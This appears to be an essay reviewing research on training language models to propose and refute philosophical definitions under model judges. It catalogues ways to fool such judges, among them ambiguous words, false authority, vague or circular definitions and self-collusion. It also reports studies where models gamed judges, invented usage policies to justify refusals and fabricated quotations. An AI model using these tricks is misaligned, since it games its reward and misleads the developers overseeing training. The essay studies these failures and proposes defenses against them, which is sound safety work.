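If a judge accepts a bad case because of some feature of the story, reinforcement learning will lead the model to write more stories with that feature. The judge will make the same mistake about them, so its mistakes will no longer be independent. For example, suppose one in ten of a model's bad cases depends on an ambiguous word, and the judge accepts all of these and no other bad cases. If the model learns to use an ambiguous word every time, the judge's error rate on bad cases rises from 10% to 100%, although the judge hasn't changed.

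In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which of a judge's mistakes a model exploits first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge and its verdicts as the only reward. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For 14 such patterns, they measured in advance how often the model produced the pattern and how often the judge accepted it, and multiplied the two rates. The model came to exploit a pattern in 12 of the main runs, and it always started with the one that had the highest product. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those 12 runs.

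The model almost never produced these patterns on its own, so Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its earlier training examples. Drucker and Mahowald's raters found that models already write plenty of bad counterexamples, so nobody would need to add those.

The model exploited the judge only on hard problems, which it had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. This follows from the training method, which compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If the judge accepts a fraction q of the eight, the weight on each accepted attempt is

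√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The weight is 0.54 if the judge accepts six attempts and 2.47 if it accepts only one. On a hard problem, the only answer the judge accepts may be a worthless one, which training then reinforces strongly. A correct definition is the hardest possible problem for a model that writes counterexamples, because no genuine counterexample exists. Every reward therefore goes to a false refutation, and training reinforces each one more strongly when the judge accepts fewer of them.

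Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using judges that could not see the right answers. One judge accepted 57% of the smaller model's answers to new problems before training and 91% afterwards, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Across all 12 pairings of model and judge, the judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers before training and between 47% and 99% afterwards. Within each family of models, the larger judges accepted wrong answers less often.

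The wrong answers were often fluent and nearly right. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added the three numbers and got 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge in Wang's main experiments accepted this answer. Similarly, a philosophical case can have a realistic story and a sound verdict but fail because the character doesn't meet one condition of the definition.

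### Ways to win without refuting a definition

A model could get a judge to accept a bad counterexample in several ways. All the definitions in this table are roughly correct, and none of the cases refutes them.

| Method | Definition | Case offered | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade on an ambiguous word | A gift is something that one person gives another without asking for anything in return | Tom gives his sister a cold, which is not a gift | "Giving" someone a cold means infecting them, not handing something over |
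| Leave the story underdescribed | Stealing is taking someone's property without permission, intending to keep it | Maria takes home her neighbour's old bicycle to keep, but she isn't stealing | The verdict is right only if the neighbour agreed, and in that case the definition gives the same verdict |
| Write the verdict into the story | Lying is saying what you believe is false in order to deceive someone | Omar, who has never told a lie, feels fine but tells his boss that he is ill | The story calls Omar truthful but gives no reason to think that he isn't lying now |
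| Use a borderline case | An island is a piece of land, smaller than a continent, with water all round it | A rock in a river, just big enough to sit on, is not an island | People have no clear verdict about the rock |
| Cite false authority | A widow is a woman whose spouse has died and who hasn't remarried | Inês's husband died in May, but legal scholars agree that she isn't a widow until the courts settle his estate | The scholars' agreement is made up |

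A model that can choose its targets could also attack only weak definitions. For example, it could ignore every serious definition of knowledge and refute "a bird is an animal that flies" with a penguin. A better judge would not prevent this, because the counterexample is genuine. Developers would have to choose the definitions themselves, or give a larger reward for refuting one that has survived earlier attacks.

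Models have already learned to use false authority. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models on requests that have no checkable answer. One, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, learned to refuse the request, make up a usage policy that prohibited it, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. On a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, this model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Adding the assessment is similar to writing the verdict into the story of a counterexample.

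The closest evidence about refuters comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). One copy of a model solved mathematics problems and another criticised the solutions, while a weaker model judged whether the answers were right. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer. In early experiments without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the judge soon rejected almost every answer, right or wrong, because it favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

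### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

A judge of counterexamples has to tell good objections from bad ones. The research organisation Redwood Research has a dataset for testing this ability, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) is based on the premise that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions. For example, people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that it has trouble with infinite amounts of happiness, and that this objection is irrelevant to someone who defends it only for finite amounts.

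The dataset now has 560 positions and 1,461 arguments against them, with 2,140 expert ratings. Raters score each argument from 0 to 1 on seven scales, including centrality (how much the position depends on the claims under attack) and strength (how far the argument refutes those claims). Multiplying these two scores gives an estimate of how much the argument damages the position. An appeal to authority adds nothing to strength. But adding bad objections to a good one usually doesn't lower the product, so a model rewarded for the product alone could list a dozen objections in case one works. The raters' overall score, which also accounts for errors and padding, would be a safer reward.

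One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, since the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave the objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it "devastating". The experts gave nearly full marks to a different objection, that the second premise contains a hidden moral claim, because it implies that Bertie ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks he ought to do.

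To measure agreement, four people rated the same 52 arguments, and two others rated some of them. Their first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 on a weighted combination of the scales. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours, which reduced the differences to between 0.06 and 0.07. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from the final average by 0.17. These figures somewhat overstate the raters' reliability, because the average includes each person's own ratings, but the raters still agreed with one another much more than GPT-5 agreed with them.

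Most large disagreements among the raters were about what a position or argument meant. Three remained after the discussion, and one was about an argument much like a counterexample. The position is that only active interference by other people makes someone less free. The critic compares a person born without legs to one whose legs the government removed at birth, and says it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. The raters' overall scores for this argument ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing they found the comparison.

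The premise that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions therefore applies less to counterexamples than to other objections. A counterexample depends on a verdict about a case, so people who disagree about the verdict will usually disagree about the counterexample. Cooper and colleagues found that differences in intuition caused far fewer disagreements than differences in interpretation, but their dataset includes many arguments that don't depend on a case.

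One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a model that matches the ratings is largely matching her judgement. The arguments written by models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising who wrote an argument.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combines LMCA with two other tests. LMCA makes up 60% of the index. A consistency test, which checks for errors such as rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone, makes up 20%, and multiple-choice questions about decision theory make up the other 20%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100, with a margin of error of 2.1. The highest achievable score is probably about 91, because expert ratings are noisy. According to Epoch AI, an LMCA score is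 the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100, and even an ideal judge would probably get only about 85 on LMCA.

Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, so the models released since August probably do better. But the index measures how well models judge existing arguments, not how well they would judge arguments from a model trained to get high scores from those judges.

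### A judge trained on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 post about LMCA, reports an attempt to build a better judge by training Qwen 3.6-27B to predict the experts' ratings of arguments. On arguments the model had not seen, the training closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, which was still the better judge.

Most of the improvement was on bad arguments. One test set included 58 model-written arguments that the experts had rated at 0.1 or below. The original model gave 29% of these a score of at least 0.9, and the trained model gave none of them a score that high. Among 42 human-written arguments rated equally low, the original model scored 10% at 0.9 or above, and the trained model scored none that high. Some of the model-written arguments were in the dataset because other judges had overrated them, so the original model might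 do better on a typical sample.

A judge that made no mistakes on 58 arguments could still have an error rate as high as about 5%, by the rule applied earlier to definitions that survive 300 cases. At that rate, a model that tried 20 bad arguments would have a 64% chance of getting the judge to accept at least one. And if developers used the judge's score as the reward, a worthless argument that scored 0.8 would still earn 0.8.

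The judge might have learned to mark down a style of writing instead of bad reasoning. To test this, the researchers reworded the arguments. The trained model's scores hardly changed, and it remained better than the original model, so it had not simply memorised the wording of bad arguments. But the original model's scores also hardly changed, even though it had overrated many worthless arguments. A judge can therefore score paraphrases consistently and still be wrong, for example by relying on the kind of objection or the order in which an argument makes its points, which rewording can leave unchanged.

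The researchers also translated the arguments into Mandarin. In two of the five ways they split the data, the trained judge did worse than the original on the translations. Longer training may fix this. In a follow-up on one of the five splits, it cut the error on Mandarin arguments from 0.084 to 0.055.

Nobody had yet trained a model to write arguments that this judge would rate highly. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* calls this a natural next step and predicts that models will find many ways to exploit the judge. Wang's judges also did much better before anyone trained a model against them.

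### Controls, abstention and additional judges

Developers could mix in sound definitions as controls, without labelling them, and penalise the model for offering a counterexample to one. They would also learn how often the judge accepts bad cases as training goes on. But the penalty would have to be large. Suppose that a fifth of the definitions are controls, that the model earns 1 for each accepted counterexample to the others, and that it has a trick that fools the judge 90% of the time. If a counterexample to a control costs 1, using the trick on every definition earns an average of

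0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.52

The trick raises the model's expected reward unless the penalty is above 3.6. A penalty that large would also discourage good counterexamples. If the model were 75% sure that it had found a real one, and thought that the definition was a control if it hadn't, its expected reward would be higher if it stayed silent.

The model might also learn to recognise the controls. If they were all as familiar as "a bachelor is an unmarried man", the model could leave them alone and use its trick on everything else. Developers could make this harder by including each control twice, once in full and once with a condition missing, so that the model has to work out which version is sound.

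The experiments with SymCE suggest that giving credit for abstaining helps when the model is guessing. But the incentive to abstain weakens as the model gets better at fooling the judge. Suppose developers use the scoring suggested for theorems, with 1 for an accepted counterexample, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for abstaining. If the definition is correct, a supposed counterexample that fools the judge 10% of the time earns −0.8 on average, so the model scores better by abstaining. One that fools the judge 90% of the time earns 0.8, so the model scores better by submitting it. Asking for honesty may not be enough either. Kenton and colleagues tried a prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic still earned more when the judge rejected them.

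Additional judges help a great deal if their mistakes are independent. If three judges each accept 10% of bad cases and all three have to agree, only one bad case in a thousand gets through, and the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is about 2%. But the panel also rejects more good cases. If each judge accepts 80% of good cases, all three accept only about half of them.

Different models can share a weakness, however. The Llama model that made up usage policies learned to do so from a judge with only 4 billion parameters, but the trick also fooled two stronger models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Liu, Yu and colleagues had trained the small judge to imitate gpt-oss-120b's ratings, so it is not very surprising that the same trick fooled both. GPT-4.1 had no such connection to the small judge, so its mistake is better evidence that judges share weaknesses.

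A second judge that plays no part in training can still warn a developer that something is wrong. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained models with judges that gave a score without reasoning first, the models' scores from those judges rose while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With judges that reasoned first, both scores rose, so a developer comparing them would have had no warning that the model was learning to fool both judges.

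Developers could also block each trick once they find it. Lyu and colleagues tried this in four runs by rejecting one pattern with a fixed rule, and the model exploited another pattern instead. Developers would do better to look for likely tricks before training, by checking how often the model writes each kind of bad case and how often the judge accepts it.

### Replies and human audits

A judge might make fewer mistakes if it were given arguments from both sides. In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a critic with a word limit stopped the other copy of the model from exploiting the judge. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. Adding the critic raised the peak to 74.7% and kept accuracy near it for much longer. When a program marked the answers instead, accuracy peaked at 77.3%.

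The 150-word limit also stopped critics from explaining complicated points. That might matter less for counterexamples, since the story about Smith and the ten coins fits easily within the limit. Kenton and colleagues could compensate for an even weaker judge by letting the solver reply to the critic. Someone defending a philosophical definition could use such a reply to point out that "gives" means something different when Tom gives his sister a cold.

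People could also check a sample of the counterexamples that the judge accepts, but a small check can be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge of software projects that developers adjusted until it matched 80% of human labels on a small subset. It matched only 51.9% on the full set. The sample should therefore exclude any cases used to adjust the judge. It should also come from the latest version of the model being trained, because the ways the model gets bad counterexamples accepted change during training.

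These audits are slow. LMCA's raters needed about 5 to 15 minutes for a short position and argument, so one person would need about 8 to 25 hours to check 100 counterexamples. Developers would probably want at least two people to check each one, given how often Drucker and Mahowald's raters disagreed.

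## Proposer and refuter models trained against each other

Developers could train a second model, the proposer, to write definitions for the refuter to attack and to repair them whenever the refuter finds a counterexample. If both models improved, each would give the other harder practice. AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at Go and chess by playing against itself in this way, starting with only the rules. Unlike Go, though, a game about definitions has no rules that settle who has won, so it needs a judge.

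### The game step by step

1. The proposer writes a definition of some concept.
2. The refuter describes a case that the definition supposedly gets wrong, or passes.
3. The judge decides whether the case refutes the definition.
4. If it does, the proposer repairs the definition. The refuter then attacks again, until it passes or runs out of attempts.
5. After many games, reinforcement learning updates both models.

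The simplest payoffs come from *RLAC* (2025), which trained one model to write biographies and short programs and another to find mistakes in them. If the critic finds a real mistake, it earns 1 and the writer earns 0. Otherwise the writer earns 1 and the critic earns 0. A definition is correct only if it gets every case right, so we can score it by its worst case. Let R(D, c) be 1 if definition D classifies case c correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The two models are then working on

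max over D of min over c of R(D, c)

The proposer looks for the definition that does best on its worst case, and the refuter looks for that case. Nobody has to list all possible cases, as long as the refuter is good at finding the ones where a definition fails.

With these rewards, the refuter gets 0 both for passing and for a rejected counterexample, so it loses nothing by attacking a sound definition. The scoring suggested earlier for theorems fixes this.

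| What happens | Refuter earns | Proposer earns |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts the counterexample | 1 | 0 |
| The judge rejects it | −1 | 1 |
| The refuter passes | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the proposer begins with "a friend is a person you like who also likes you". The refuter describes Lena, who buys coffee from the same barista every morning. They like each other, but they don't know each other's names and have only talked about the weather. The definition implies that they are friends, but they don't seem to be. The judge accepts the case, so the refuter earns 1 and the proposer earns 0. The proposer then adds the condition that you know the person well.

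In the next round, the refuter describes two sisters who like each other and know each other well, and claims that they are relatives, not friends. This is a false refutation, since sisters can be friends. The refuter loses a point if the judge correctly rejects it. If the judge accepts it, the proposer adds "and who is not a relative", which makes the definition worse.

### The Counterexample Game

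Drucker and Mahowald ran a loop much like this one, but they prompted their models rather than training them. Their loop also had no judge to assess each counterexample before the revision, so a model had to revise the definition every time, whether the counterexample was good or bad.

They chose ten nouns and ten verbs as concepts, and Drucker wrote a simple starting definition for each, including the one for "friend" above. In one set of chains, Claude Opus 4.5 filled both roles for ten rounds, with six chains per concept, for a total of 1,200 rounds. In the other set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds per chain, for a total of 6,000. In half of the chains the models were given all the earlier counterexamples and repairs, and in the other half only the current definition. The instructions for repairs ruled out switching to another concept,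 making the definition trivial, or merely listing exceptions.

As the judge, Opus accepted 60% of the 60 counterexamples that people also judged, while the five human raters accepted 32% on average. Its agreement with the raters' majority verdict was 0.42 on Cohen's kappa, higher than the agreement between any two raters (at most 0.38). This comparison favors Opus slightly, because a majority verdict is less erratic than one person's. Opus's agreement with individual raters ranged from 0.23 to 0.46.

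The direction of the disagreements matters more for training. Five raters each judged 60 items, giving 300 comparisons with Opus. In 96 of these, the rater rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted, while in only 12 the rater accepted one that Opus rejected. We calculate that Opus accepted 47% of the cases that a rater rejected, and rejected about 13% of those that a rater accepted. If developers used Opus as the judge, just over half of the rewards would go to counterexamples that a typical rater would reject.

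One of these was about games. After a stressed professional poker player had refuted "a game is an activity done for fun", which everyone accepted, the next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five raters said that this isn't a game. Opus said that it is, and appealed to developmental psychologists and game theorists. (Opus's verdict isn't silly, since plenty of parents would call make-believe a game.)

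Opus also rated how the chains developed. In the mixed chains:

| | At the start | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Valid counterexamples | 48% | 9% |
| Average length of the definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Conciseness, out of 5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |

Rated accuracy rose modestly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. When Opus was both proposer and refuter, 69% of the first counterexamples were valid, but only 17% to 30% of those in the last five rounds were. Seeing the history did not help, as 35% of counterexamples in the Opus chains were valid with it and 36% without it.

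Part of the early fall in valid counterexamples probably happened because the definitions improved, leaving fewer exceptions to find. Improvement doesn't explain the rest of the fall well, because the definitions kept growing long after their rated accuracy had stopped rising. But a single model produced all these ratings, and it probably rated the counterexamples too generously. Its five-point scale may also have been too coarse to show small improvements.

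Drucker and Mahowald offer several explanations. Many counterexamples were invalid, so the repairs answered problems that did not exist. In the mixed chains, only about a fifth were valid, so about 40 of the 50 repairs in a typical chain were unnecessary. When a counterexample was valid, the repairing model often added an exception instead of finding what was wrong. The models may also treat length as a sign of quality. They also repeatedly added and dropped some conditions. For example, the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not just know facts, was added or dropped about four times per chain.

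Opus's success rate also varied by concept. It found valid counterexamples to 55% of the definitions of "neighbour" it attacked, but to only 12% of those of "mistake". These differences were fairly consistent from chain to chain, so they seem to come from the concepts themselves. Some concepts may be harder to define, and others, such as lying, may be easier for a model because philosophers have written so much about them.

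Nobody has tried the same game with people. Drucker and Mahowald point out that philosophers have improved their theories over long periods, for example in the literature on causation, but those philosophers had years to work and could drop a bad line of thought. Ten rounds of compulsory repairs might make a graduate student's definitions long and list-like too, and it isn't clear that philosophers' sixty years of repairs to the definition of knowledge went differently. A small study could test this by asking philosophers to play ten rounds under the same rules and mixing their counterexamples with the models' before anyone rates them.

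### What training adds when the referee is reliable

An untrained refuter has no particular incentive to avoid bad counterexamples, but training would provide one if it penalized them. The evidence that this works comes from fields where something other than a model's opinion determines the winner.

*RLAC* is the most similar to the game about definitions. One model writes an eight-sentence biography, a second model, the critic, flags a statement as false, and an automatic fact-checker compares that statement with Wikipedia. Training raised the share of correct facts from 65% to 89%. A method that checked every fact reached 87% with nearly six times as many checks. The share fell slightly at the very start of training because the critic hadn't yet learned to find real mistakes. Drucker and Mahowald's chains may have been stuck at that stage, with a refuter that never improved.

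The training depended on the fact-checker's results. When the researchers replaced them with random ones, a smaller model fell from 61.9% to 60.7%.

In theorem proving, one model can make up problems for another to practise on. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, started from about 3,300 mathematical statements in Lean. For each statement that the solver model couldn't yet prove, a conjecturer model wrote an easier, related one. Lean checked the solver's proofs. After 200 rounds, the solver, which had 7 billion parameters, had proved more of the original statements than a model with 671 billion parameters proved in four attempts at each.

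Software works in a similar way. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a single model both to plant bugs in real programs and to repair them. A planted bug has to make tests fail that passed before, and a repair has to make them pass again. If a fraction s of the repair attempts succeed, the planter earns

1 − 1.8s

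except that it earns −0.8 if all of them succeed or none do, and −1 if the bug fails the checks. A bug that one attempt in eight repairs is therefore worth 0.775, and one that half of them repair is worth only 0.1. The model improved by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points on two sets of real software problems, and did better throughout than a model trained on problems that people had prepared.

The penalty for impossible bugs suggests a problem for the proposer. If a strong refuter breaks every definition, every definition scores 0, and training has nothing to reinforce. This is likely for a concept like knowledge, which may have no correct definition. Developers could instead let the refuter attack each definition eight times and reward the proposer for the share of attacks that fail. A definition with rare exceptions would then score higher than one with common exceptions, but an incorrect definition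 could also get full marks.

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the roles of proposer and refuter. One model writes programs, and another reads them and writes tests to make them fail. A test counts only if a known correct solution can run it, and if the test predicts the wrong output, the system substitutes the right one. A refuter's case has no known correct answer to check it against. If we had a known correct definition of friendship, we could use it to check the refuter's verdict on Lena and the barista, but we would no longer need the proposer.

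### How the proposer could win without a good definition

The tricks that work for a refuter trained alone, such as ambiguous words and made-up authorities, would also work here, and the proposer has its own.

The proposer can avoid refutation by being vague. "A friend is someone with whom you share a special bond" is hard to refute, because whatever case the refuter describes, the proposer can say that the bond is special or that it isn't. Something similar happened in the biography experiment. When the researchers froze the critic and trained only the writer, the share of correct facts rose from 62% to 83%, about the same as when both were trained. But this was partly because the writer learned to say less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 when the critic was trained too.

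A proposed definition can be circular. "A friend is someone with whom you have a friendship" gets every case right. Banning the word "friend" and related words would rule out this version, but "someone who is more than an acquaintance and not merely a colleague, a relative or a lover" is nearly as circular and uses none of them.

The proposer can add an escape clause, such as "in normal circumstances", and call every counterexample abnormal. Or it can list exceptions, which explains nothing for the reasons given earlier. Models tend to produce lists even when Lean checks the proofs. Bailey and colleagues first rewarded the conjecturer only for statements that the solver found hard but could prove. The conjecturer began to write long statements whose conclusions joined many alternatives with "or", and the share of such statements rose from under 10% to over 80%. The solver could prove many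 of them but learned almost nothing useful from doing so.

If one model plays both parts, it could also cheat by co-operating with itself. Wang and colleagues warn that a model that writes both programs and tests, and can see the programs while writing the tests, will write trivial tests, because its reward as a programmer makes up for the reward it loses as a tester. The rewards of 1 and 0 protect against this, since the two sides' rewards always add up to 1. A bonus for successful repairs, say 0.5, would remove that protection, because the model could increase its total reward by planting an obvious flaw in its first definition, pointing it out, and fixing it.

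### Two players and one set of mistakes

Even if neither side used any of these tricks, both would still learn to produce what the same judge accepts. If Opus is the judge, the refuter wins with the make-believe case, and the proposer widens its definition of a game to include it. If the raters were right, the new definition is too broad, but the refuter can't correct it, because Opus would reject the case that shows the error. A perfect proposer and a perfect refuter would arrive at a definition that agrees with the judge in every case, including those the judge gets wrong.

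That is the best outcome, but the players may also find arguments and wordings that lead the judge to wrong verdicts it would not otherwise give. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou 2026), a small model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and trained on the ones it accepted. Before training, it accepted 72% of its answers, and 21% were correct. Afterwards, it accepted 94%, and 20% were correct. Judges from other companies' model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after the model's training, and a panel of three that had to be unanimous still accepted 55% of them.

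The model's accuracy was this low only because Zhou had it answer without working through the problem. When it could reason first, it got 84% right, and the gap between acceptance and truth was about 9 points. Zhou shows that the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the true success rate by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so the gap has to be small when a model is usually right. But nearly all definitions of philosophically interesting concepts are wrong, so the gap for them could be nearly 100 points.

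### Debate between models

The game about definitions resembles debate, a method that AI safety researchers proposed in 2018 for supervising systems that know more than their judges. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker model or a person decides between them. The researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth.

Drucker and Mahowald's chains had no such exchange, and debate does seem to slow down cheating. In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the model that trained without a critic soon learned to write comments in the judge's voice, and by the middle of training it did so in nearly every answer, while the model that trained with a critic didn't. Less encouragingly, the critic often admitted early in training that a solution was right, but rarely did so later. It learned to point out steps that the solver had really skipped, but also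 to quibble over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution.

Quibbles seldom persuaded the judge in mathematics, because it could often work out the answer for itself. They would succeed more often in philosophy, because "that depends on what you mean by 'know'" is sometimes a good objection.

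Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues kept the critics fixed while training the solver, and the results were no better than without a critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found in 2026 that adding a critic helped but that improving it made no measurable difference. Without training any models, the group generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each side picked its best of about ten. On programming problems, picking the solution that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, but an ordinary critic was enough to reverse this.

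The two findings are compatible. A fixed critic may remain reliable under the mild pressure of choosing the best of ten, but over thousands of training steps a model can learn what the critic misses, as the biography writer did. Training a proposer would apply that stronger pressure, so the refuter would probably have to train alongside it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate with five pairings of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and not at all in the other two. It helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. The first condition is unlikely to hold when Opus judges counterexamples written by Opus.

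People may gain more than models do from hearing both sides of an argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over little-known facts about science and technology. They recruited human judges so that about half began with a mistaken view of the topic. The share of people who chose the right one of two answers rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate. There was no such improvement when a single adviser argued for one answer, whether right or wrong. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. Larger panels of model judges did no better than smaller ones.

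So human judges would be the safer choice, if developers could afford them. But 58% is not far above guessing, and these were questions of fact, where a debater can tell the judge something new. In the case of Lena and the barista, everything relevant is already in the story. A debater could point out a detail, or an ambiguity in "know well", but if the judge considers that and still thinks the two are friends, there may be nothing left to say.

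### Changing the rules

The obvious way to discourage 95-word definitions is to penalize length. Suppose a definition of 11 words survives half of the refuter's attacks and one of 95 words survives 90%. If the penalty subtracts 0.005 per word, the short one scores 0.5 − 0.055 = 0.445 and the long one scores 0.9 − 0.475 = 0.425. At 0.004 per word, the long one scores higher. The right penalty is a guess, and some concepts may need long definitions. A length penalty also does nothing about vague definitions such as "A friend is someone with whom you share a special bond", which is also 11 words long.

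Another rule would stop the proposer from repeatedly dropping and restoring the same conditions. *Code-A1* keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed, and runs new programs on them as well as on new tests. Each repaired definition could likewise be tested against every counterexample that the judge has accepted so far. If a repair to the definition of "expert" dropped the requirement to understand principles, the counterexample that led to that requirement would immediately count against the new version. *Code-A1* removes a test from the book once a program passes it, but for definitions it would be better to keep every counterexample. A single false refutation in the book would distort every later definition, so people should check the entries.

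Held-out cases would provide a test that neither model controls. Developers could collect 200 cases about friendship, ask people for their verdicts, and never show the cases to either model. Periodically, someone who has only the definition would use it to sort the cases. This catches definitions that fit the judge's mistakes or merely list old exceptions. It also catches many vague ones, because two people applying "a special bond" will often disagree about whether a case meets the condition. It won't catch a circular definition, which would get a perfect score. The test also becomes less reliable with reuse. If developers compare hundreds of definitions on the same 200 cases and keep the best, the winner will owe its place partly to luck.

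Using a fixed judge from outside the game has had mixed results. Bailey and colleagues kept their conjecturer's share of "or" statements near its starting level for the whole run by having a frozen copy of the original model score each statement for clarity and relevance, and multiplying this score by the reward for difficulty. The solver's projected ceiling was only slightly higher, at 67.1% of the problems solved instead of 65.5%. But the frozen model only had to judge style and relevance, while Lean checked the proofs. The judges that accepted Zhou's wrong answers were also frozen, and some came from outside the game.

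Changing the order of the judge's steps did work for Zhou. When the judge was told to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, with the solution still in view, it accepted 1.2%. A judge of counterexamples could likewise read the story without the definition or either model's argument, write down whether Lena and the barista are friends, and only then see what the refuter claims. The story could still mislead the judge, for instance by making the barista sound cold.

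Zhou's method also depends on how well the judge can solve the problems itself. A judge that answers first accepts wrong answers no more often than it gets the problem wrong, and Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems. On programming tasks, a smaller judge that was usually wrong did slightly worse when it answered first. Zhou could look up the judge's accuracy on school mathematics. To measure its accuracy on friendship, developers would have to ask people about a large sample of cases, and they couldn't score the judge on cases where people disagreed.
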